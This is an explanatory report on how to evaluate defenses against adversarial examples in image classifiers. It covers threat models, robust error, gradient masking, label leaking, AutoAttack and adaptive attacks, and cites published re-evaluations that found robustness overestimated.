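# Testing adversarial defenses with several attacks and reporting confidence intervals on robust error

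## What robust error is and why it can only be estimated

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the altered picture a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the two pictures side by side.

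Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which are training methods or added components intended to make a model resist such changes. These have helped, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. To test a defense, evaluators attack it and count the wrong answers. This count is harder to interpret than an ordinary test score, so careful evaluators run several different attacks and report a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limited number of test inputs.

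### The threat model

A claim of robustness is vague without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one, often no experiment could disprove the defender's claim.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so withstanding untargeted attacks supports a stronger claim for a defense. But in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) chose targeted attacks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many similar classes, reasoning that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

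A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, since nobody can count on keeping the design secret. A defense that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the converse does not hold.

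The size of the permitted change can be measured by ℓ∞ distance. An image is a list of values, one for each color channel of each pixel, and the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between corresponding values. A limit of ε on this distance lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. On a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 means that a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 8/255, or about 0.031, so anyone comparing papers has to check the scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, sets the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Both limits come from earlier work, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same.

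Real attackers need not respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They argue for using it because it is exact and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The choice of ε also affects rankings considerably. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on a different distance, ℓ2 (Euclidean), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places.

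### Robust error and clean error

Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs on which the model is wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted change makes the model wrong. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, y for the correct answer, and E for the average over the inputs that the model is meant to handle. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

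clean error = E [ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

robust error = E [ max 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ], where the maximum runs over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a change separately for each input. The indicator is 1 if the model misclassifies even one permitted point x′. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 1,000 unmodified images, and for each of another 340, some permitted change would make it wrong. Its clean error on these images is 6% and its robust error is 40%. Robust error includes the first 60 because changing nothing is also permitted, so it can never be lower than clean error. Some papers count only inputs that the model classified correctly before any change, which makes the denominator 940.

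*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formula with a loss in place of the indicator. A loss is a smooth score that grows as the model's answer gets worse, so it is suitable for training. The indicator is the right choice for reporting error rates.

### Why the maximum is out of reach

Clean error is easy to estimate by running the model on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and taking the average. Estimating robust error requires searching around each input for a nearby one that the model gets wrong. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with ε = 8 each can take 17 whole-number settings, so each original has roughly 10^3780 permitted variants. Trying some of them at random does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials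 have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

There is probably no fast way to compute robust error exactly for every network. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time should grow very quickly with network size. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

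Programs called verifiers can give exact answers for small networks by either finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists within the limit. They do not yet work on the models people care about, a problem that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes as open. One set of tasks in that competition uses vision transformers, a modern type of image model, cut down to two or three layers. These tasks set ε at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, an eighth of the usual limit, and the models classify only about 60% of clean images correctly. Other tasks use much larger networks, including one with 138 million parameters, though some of that network's tasks let the attacker change only a single pixel.

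### How attacks search for a wrong answer

For most models, then, evaluators use a search instead of computing the maximum exactly. The indicator can't guide the search, because it stays at 0 until the model's answer changes. Most attacks therefore try to raise a loss and then check whether the answer has changed. Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly in this report.

The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also tested the least-likely-class variant, which steps toward the class that the model considers least probable and so does not need the correct label.

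**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** takes many small gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the image back within the ε limit whenever a step takes it outside. Evaluators usually start PGD from a random point within that limit and often repeat it from several.

Some attacks use only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) adapted one method, SPSA, for this purpose in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA shifts all the pixels slightly in a random pattern, then in the opposite pattern, and uses the difference between the outputs to estimate a useful direction for changing the image. Other query attacks need only the predicted label.

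In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and tries them on the target. Many also work on the target, but the success rate depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

For a model as simple as logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the single gradient step of FGSM finds the exact maximum of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, so 99% is the true robust error on those images. In a deep network, a gradient attack can miss the maximum because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients would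 do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist.

### What a success proves and what a failure does not

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, because anyone can run the altered image through the model, confirm that it lies within the limit, and see the wrong answer. The organizers of the 2026 verification competition still reran submitted examples in a fixed software environment, because rounding can flip an answer that sits right at the boundary. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists.

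The error rate measured under attack is therefore a lower bound on the robust error for the inputs tested. Equivalently, the robust accuracy reported in some papers is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those inputs.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how far the bound lies below the true robust error on networks small enough to verify. They ran PGD and an exact verifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives their results for four networks of the same design, each trained to resist a different ε (on the 0-to-1 scale).

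| ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed 27 vulnerable images at ε = 0.1, which hardly matters, but 976 at ε = 0.4, nearly a tenth of the test set. These networks are small, and PGD may miss a different share of images on large ones, where nobody can check how many it missed.

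In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created an extreme case of attacks missing adversarial examples. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points while resisting attack nearby, then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find. That left 206 inputs with a known adversarial example within the limit. An evaluator who relied on those attacks would have counted all 206 as robust. This shows that a failed attack does not prove an input is robust, though it does not show how often attacks miss adversarial examples in networks that were not trained to hide them.

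Verifiers can provide an upper limit on robust error, which is the share of inputs they fail to certify. This limit is often loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how faster verifiers, which use approximations, fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust. For a network with only 500 hidden units, Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the robust error to between 14.36% and 30.81%, because their verifier ran out of time on the remaining inputs. Croce and colleagues left certified bounds out of RobustBench for this reason, and most published figures for large models come from attacks alone.

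### Gradient masking

A defense masks its gradients when they mislead gradient-based attacks even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this as the local gradient not usefully aligning with the direction to the nearest adversarial example. For instance, a classifier may be so confident that the computed gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues trace other cases to steps with no usable derivative, randomness in the defense, and very long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Defenders can cause masking unintentionally. Masking lowers the measured error without changing the robust error, so the results table looks the same as it would for a real improvement.

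### Weak attacks and sampling error

A measured error rate can thus be wrong because the attacks were too weak. It can also be wrong because the test inputs were, by chance, easier or harder than usual. Let R be the robust error over all the inputs the model is meant to handle, Rₙ the robust error on the n inputs tested, and M the error rate measured under attack. Then:

R − M = (R − Rₙ) + (Rₙ − M)

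The term R − Rₙ is sampling error. It can be positive or negative, averages zero over repeated random samples, and tends to shrink as n grows. The other term, Rₙ − M, is the share of tested inputs that were vulnerable but survived the attacks. It is never negative, and testing more inputs will not remove it. Uesato and colleagues likewise note that ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate, whereas loss measured under a particular attack is biased downward. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides the error due to the attack into two parts, one from maximizing a substitute loss and the other from failing to fully maximize that substitute.

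In the example of 1,000 images with a robust error of 40%, if the attacks leave the model wrong on only 370 images, M is 37%. If R, the robust error over all inputs, is 41.5%, then M is 4.5 points too low, with 3 points due to weak attacks and 1.5 due to the sample. A different sample of 1,000 images might have had an Rₙ of 45%, and if the attacks again missed 3 points, M would have been 42%, slightly above R. M is therefore guaranteed to be a lower bound only on Rₙ, the robust error on the tested inputs.

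Samples of about this size are common because strong attacks take a lot of compute. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 random ImageNet images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests robustness on 1,024 validation images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that needed less compute, so they could test all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Sampling error is very small with that many images, but the number of adversarial examples the attacks missed is still unknown.

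Weak attacks and sampling error need separate remedies. For weak attacks, evaluators run an attack panel, a set of different attacks on the same defense under the same threat model, because one may succeed where another fails. For sampling error, they compute a confidence interval. A larger panel can bring M closer to Rₙ, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample, and an interval computed from M doesn't account for adversarial examples that every attack in the panel missed.

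## Why surviving one attack proves little

The case for testing a defense with several attacks comes mostly from experiments in which a defense did well against one attack and badly against another. The gaps are often too large for sampling error to explain, and in several of the experiments, careful evaluators reported their own defense's failure.

### A model that resisted only one-step attacks

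Adversarial training mixes attacked images into the training data. Before 2016 researchers had tried it only on small datasets, and Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether it would work on ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 classifier in batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with adversarial versions made with the one-step least-likely-class attack. They drew ε at random, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value.

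An adversarially trained model kept 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16 against the attack used in its training, less than four percentage points below its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% against an iterative version of the same attack, which used the same target class and perturbation limit but took up to 20 small steps.

| Attack at ε = 16 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
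|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The last row of the table shows that an iterative attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have reported 23.2% accuracy for a model whose robust accuracy was at most 1.5%. Under this attack, the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one.

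Kurakin and colleagues reported these results but still saw some protection against black-box attackers, because iterative attacks transferred poorly. Of the images that fooled one Inception v3 model under the iterative least-likely-class attack, only 13% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 56% for FGSM. The defended model also seemed to resist one-step attacks, so an attacker without access to it appeared to have few options.

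### Label leaking

In the same paper, a model trained on FGSM images was more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. It correctly classified 88.7% of the attacked images at ε = 8 and 76.6% of the clean images.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the model learned to recognize the simple, predictable change made by FGSM's single step and to infer the label from it. They call this label leaking, and they count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the correct label but misclassifies one made from the same photograph without it. The effect disappeared when they used the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied.

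An attack that raises accuracy is defective, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. This model misclassified 23.4% of the original photographs (its clean error) but only 11.3% after FGSM at ε = 8. The 11.3% is useless as a lower bound on robust error because the clean error is already a higher one.

Milder label leaking is hard to spot because it doesn't push accuracy under attack above clean accuracy. Researchers who rechecked a handwritten-digit classifier by Goodfellow and colleagues found that it had leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused so many errors on other images that the error rate still rose.

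Leaking can also distort a comparison between defenses. Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step training methods, testing most of them with FGSM. At ε = 8, the model trained on FGSM came first with 85.3%, nearly nine points ahead of the next best. With 50,000 test images, sampling error could explain only a fraction of a point of that lead, so a confidence interval would have made the wrong method look like the clear winner. The researchers marked the figure as artificially high and recommended other training methods.

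### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why training on one-step attacks fails. Training lowers the loss at the altered image x₁ that the one-step attack produces. Ideally, the model achieves this by having a low loss everywhere within the limit. But the attack computes x₁ from the model's own gradient, so training can also lower the loss by making that gradient a poor guide. In that case

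loss at x₁ ≪ max loss at x′, where the maximum runs over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

and the model is as vulnerable as before, though the training loss is low. The authors call this a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted.

To check whether this had happened, they examined the defended Inception v3 from the 2016 experiment. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% against the defended one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were larger on average in the defended model (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but the loss curved so sharply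 close to each image that they pointed the wrong way.

This diagnosis suggests that an attacker can fix the problem with little extra computation by moving away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half of ε for a step in a random direction and the other half for a single gradient step. They also tried attacks computed on other models. The table gives error rates on 10,000 random test images at ε = 16/256.

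| Attack | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The defended model's clean error was 22.0%, so the plain one-step attack seemed to add less than five points. Adding the random step raised the error to 64.8%, still with only one gradient computation. This attack also did better than two gradient steps, so the first gradient was less useful than a random direction. On the ordinary model, two gradient steps did better.

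A transfer attack built on Inception v4, with no access to the defended model, caused more errors (36.3%) than a one-step attack that used full knowledge of the model's parameters (26.6%). An attacker with full access can also run the transfer attack, so the 26.6% figure understated the true robust error. The result also undercut the earlier hope that the defended model would be safe from black-box attacks.

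Attacks computed on the defended model were also weaker against other models. Images made on the ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, while images made on the defended version caused 31.1%. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, as the theory predicts, and had not simply led the model to memorize the kind of change it met in training.

A model trained on an improved attack can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the improved random-step attack, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. Their main proposal was therefore to train partly on attacks computed on other, fixed models, whose gradients the training cannot degrade. This improved robustness to transferred attacks, but the models remained vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks.

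High average accuracy over many attacks is also weak evidence of security, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works. A 2017 contest on adversarial examples ranked defenses by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks. The winner averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry, which randomly altered images before classifying them, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

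### Forty-nine published defenses under one panel

These examples might be unusual, so it matters how often published evaluations go wrong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a panel of attacks called AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers. AutoAttack consists of two versions of PGD with different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer; and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. Croce and Hein kept the settings fixed and did not adapt the attacks to any defense.

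Robust accuracy under the panel was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 models. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the other model, the panel's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used much more computation, with 180 restarts of a PGD variant. All nine randomized defenses that Croce and Hein tested separately also scored lower than reported.

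Some of the smaller reductions may reflect sampling error rather than a bad evaluation, since the median reduction was about four points and some of the original papers had used only part of the test set. Sampling error can't explain the large reductions. One digit classifier fell from a published robust accuracy of 64.25% to zero. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the two with the highest published figures fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and from 66.9% to 26.93%. Both had seemed to beat the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues by about 20 points, but they ended up below its 44.04%.

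No single attack in the panel would have been enough. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss brought accuracy below the published figure for only 21 of the 49 models, Square Attack for 17, FAB for 39, and PGD with the newer loss for 45. The next table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack. One is the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The others are a network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy (Pang and colleagues, 2020), one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives (Chan and colleagues, 2020), and one that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer (Xiao and colleagues, 2020).

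| Defense | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, newer loss | FAB | Square Attack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 47.04% |
| Replacement loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 15.5% |
| Strongest activations only | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 52.4% |

Each of the last three defenses defeats a different attack. Cross-entropy PGD is nearly useless against the replacement loss but almost sufficient by itself against the Jacobian penalty. Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on the first and third models and the strongest on the last. FAB failed on every image that the last model had classified correctly.

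Croce and Hein summarized this with each attack's largest shortfall, the most accuracy it left on any model above what the best attack left on that model. The shortfall was under 12 percentage points for PGD with the newer loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for PGD with cross-entropy. The figure for Square Attack, if anything, understates how far it can fall short. On another model, listed in the paper's appendix, it left 88.55% accuracy where PGD with the newer loss left 0.01%.

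### Would one well-tuned attack have been enough?

A single well-tuned PGD run often comes close to the panel of four attacks, so a skeptic could say, with some justification, that running all four is unnecessary work. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD, with 100 steps and five restarts, on the models they evaluated. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, PGD with momentum, cross-entropy and a step size of ε/4 left 44.81% accuracy, against 44.04% for the full panel. These settings came within five percentage points of the panel on 16 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255.

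On the other nine models, the gap ranged from 9 to 86 points, and the PGD result gave little indication of which models these were. Two of the 25 scored almost the same under this PGD run, 56.78% and 56.01%, but under the panel the first scored 53.42% and the second 43.48%. Someone who ran only PGD would have had no reason to treat them differently.

Better tuning helps, but the best settings differ between defenses. On one model, PGD with the newer loss left 53.27% accuracy at a step size of ε/4 and 39.16% at 2ε, while for most other models 2ε was clearly the worse choice. An evaluator has to try both to find this out, which already means running several attacks. Croce and Hein tried 18 combinations of loss, step size and momentum on each model, and sometimes even the best left higher accuracy than the panel did. It left 38.23% on the first model, compared with 29.35% for the panel, and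 33.46% on the model that keeps only the strongest activations, compared with 18.50%.

Repeating one attack many more times does not always help either. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) ran PGD with 10,000 random restarts on each of 500 handwritten digits. They compared it with a different kind of attack, which uses the fact that many networks divide the input space into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear inside each one. This attack finds the smallest successful change within a region, then samples a nearby region and tries again.

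One of the networks had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes and was tested against ℓ2 changes of size up to 2. Its accuracy was 81.2% under PGD with one starting point, 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 starting points, and 3.2% under the new attack. This test is harder than the one the network was trained for because it uses a different distance, but the threat model was the same for all the attacks. The new attack was not always the strongest. On a network trained against ℓ2 changes, at a limit of 2.5, accuracy was 41.6% under the new attack and 36.6% under PGD with 10,000 starting points.

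### Image defenses in 2025 and 2026

The examples so far are several years old, but large overestimates of robustness still occur, even though standard attack panels have since become easy to run. Many recent cases involve purification, in which a defense processes an image to remove the attacker's changes before classifying it.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, proposed purifying an image's internal representation in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Using AutoAttack, they reported 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with a previous best of 71.7%. They later acknowledged in an appendix that a coding oversight had masked the gradients. They accepted that one of their two variants fails, but said the other still withstood an attack that uses no gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reran AutoAttack with the gradients corrected,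 and the two variants' robust accuracy fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so a single bug can disable all three.

Diffusion purifiers add random noise to an image and then remove it with an image-generating model. Because they are slow and random, their gradients take a lot of computation and are unreliable. Attackers handle the randomness by averaging gradients over many runs. For steps without a usable derivative, they can substitute a simpler function when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA. Measured robustness can depend heavily on which attack is used. For DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, Wesego and Rooshenas list 81.40% robust accuracy under BPDA and 51.25% under PGD, both with averaging. The setups probably differed somewhat, since clean accuracy differs by two points, but that hardly explains a 30-point gap.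 Two other re-evaluations of diffusion purification, cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), found 46.84% and 45.83%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation for BPDA's weakness here. When computing gradients, BPDA usually replaces the purifier with the identity function, which amounts to assuming that the purifier leaves the image unchanged. That is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the substitute gradient does not match what the purifier does.

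The choice of attack can reverse a ranking, as results for the new defense in *TARO* show. The defense adjusts each image using a diffusion model at several noise levels. Under PGD with an approximate gradient, the basic version scored 88.27%, and a version with an added model of the attacker's changes scored 86.91%. Under AutoAttack, with gradients through the whole purification process, the basic version fell to 71.09% while the other scored 87.50%. Wesego and Rooshenas could run AutoAttack on only 128 images, so sampling error could be several points, but if they had used only PGD, they would have missed most of the difference between the versions.

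Gradient masking can occur without any defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested ordinary image classifiers for voting and found that some were so confident after training that their gradients rounded to zero. These models looked robust until the attack used a different loss.

Some defenses hold up. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined purifiers that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The accuracy of one collapsed under adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for a particular defense. Another, which reconstructs images more realistically, lost only a little accuracy. PGD with its true gradients was the best attack on it or close to the best, as expected if the gradients are informative, but at the larger perturbation limit of 16/255 an attack with substitute gradients sometimes did better. This is stronger evidence than surviving PGD alone, because the tests included several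 ways around possible gradient masking and most of them gained little.

The people proposing a defense usually have to run such checks themselves. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also point out that researchers rarely consider breaking one more defense publishable, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at a time. A recent defense may therefore have no published break because nobody else has seriously attacked it.

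## Choosing the attacks and checking that they work

A new defense has usually not been attacked before, so the person evaluating it has to choose the attacks and check that each one works. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues suggest roughly this order: fix the threat model, run a strong gradient attack, add attacks that fail for different reasons, and design an attack for this defense.

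### Building the panel

An attack counts against a defense only if it stays within the defense's threat model. If defenders claim to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute their claim. But the threat model should not limit the attacker's effort. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

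Evaluators usually start with PGD for ℓ∞ limits. For ℓ2 limits, they usually start with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. Evaluators should also try at least ten random starting points.

The other attacks should make up for the weaknesses of the first. A different loss can help when the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. A gradient-free attack such as SPSA can work when all the gradients are misleading, as long as the evaluator can see the model's confidence scores. If the defense also rounds or hides the scores, the evaluator can use an attack that needs only the predicted label, though this may take more than 100,000 queries. Gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomized defenses.

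For a transfer attack, the substitute should be as similar as possible to the defended model, and the same network without the defense is often a good choice. Random search is the simplest attack to add. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred images. If this finds an adversarial example that the other attacks missed, those attacks need to be improved.

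A long list of attacks can still lack variety. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly identical to PGD except that it starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby, so a defense that defeats one will probably defeat the other. The original evaluation of one 2019 defense, a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions, used PGD, BIM and a similar attack with momentum. It ran only 10 steps of size ε/10, which is just enough to reach the edge of the permitted range if every step goes in the same direction.

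Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the PGD test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Accuracy fell from 48% to 26% when they tripled the step size, to 10% when they used 250 steps, and to 7% when they repeated the attack three times. A different kind of attack, published after the defense, succeeded on the remaining images.

### AutoAttack, the standard panel

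AutoAttack, the panel from the previous section, counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds.

| Attack | What it does | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size and the usual loss | 100 iterations |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 iterations |
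| Square Attack | Random search using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which for CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Targeting is worth the extra computation on color images. Croce and Hein found that nine targeted runs of APGD with this loss beat five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 color-image models, once by more than 12 percentage points.

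Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and its loss usually stops rising after a few iterations. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and shrinks it when progress slows. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a check if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
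- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not shrink at that check.

After halving its step size, APGD continues from the best point it has found, so it explores widely at first and later searches near that best point. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models. It did worse mostly on models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε.

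The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with another weakness of PGD. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, where the sum runs over all i ≠ y

If the model is so confident that p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, the whole gradient is zero. Multiplying every logit by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the model's answers. The DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between logits by another:

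DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), where the maximum runs over all i ≠ y

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only if the model is wrong. Rescaling all the logits or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the loss.

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and p_y is 87%. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss at −200/400 = −0.5, but p_y then differs from 1 by only about 10^−87. Cross-entropy then gives the attacker no usable gradient, while the DLR loss works as before.

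To aim at a particular class t, Croce and Hein use

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator includes the fourth-largest logit because, with the original denominator, the loss would stay at exactly −1 whenever the correct class had the largest logit and the target class the third-largest.

For a CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), almost every entry in the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. The defense kept 79.67% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% against APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

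### Why a fixed panel is only a minimum

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many defenses that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

A panel therefore needs an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders later change the defense, the evaluator has to redesign the attack to account for the change.

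Running just any adaptive attack is not enough, however. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they chose from leading conferences. They say that almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, though their summaries describe three that had not. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen was the defense that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. AutoAttack had left 18.50% accuracy on a version of it. The model's output jumps after tiny changes to the image, so Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the input. Using this gradient in PGD reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

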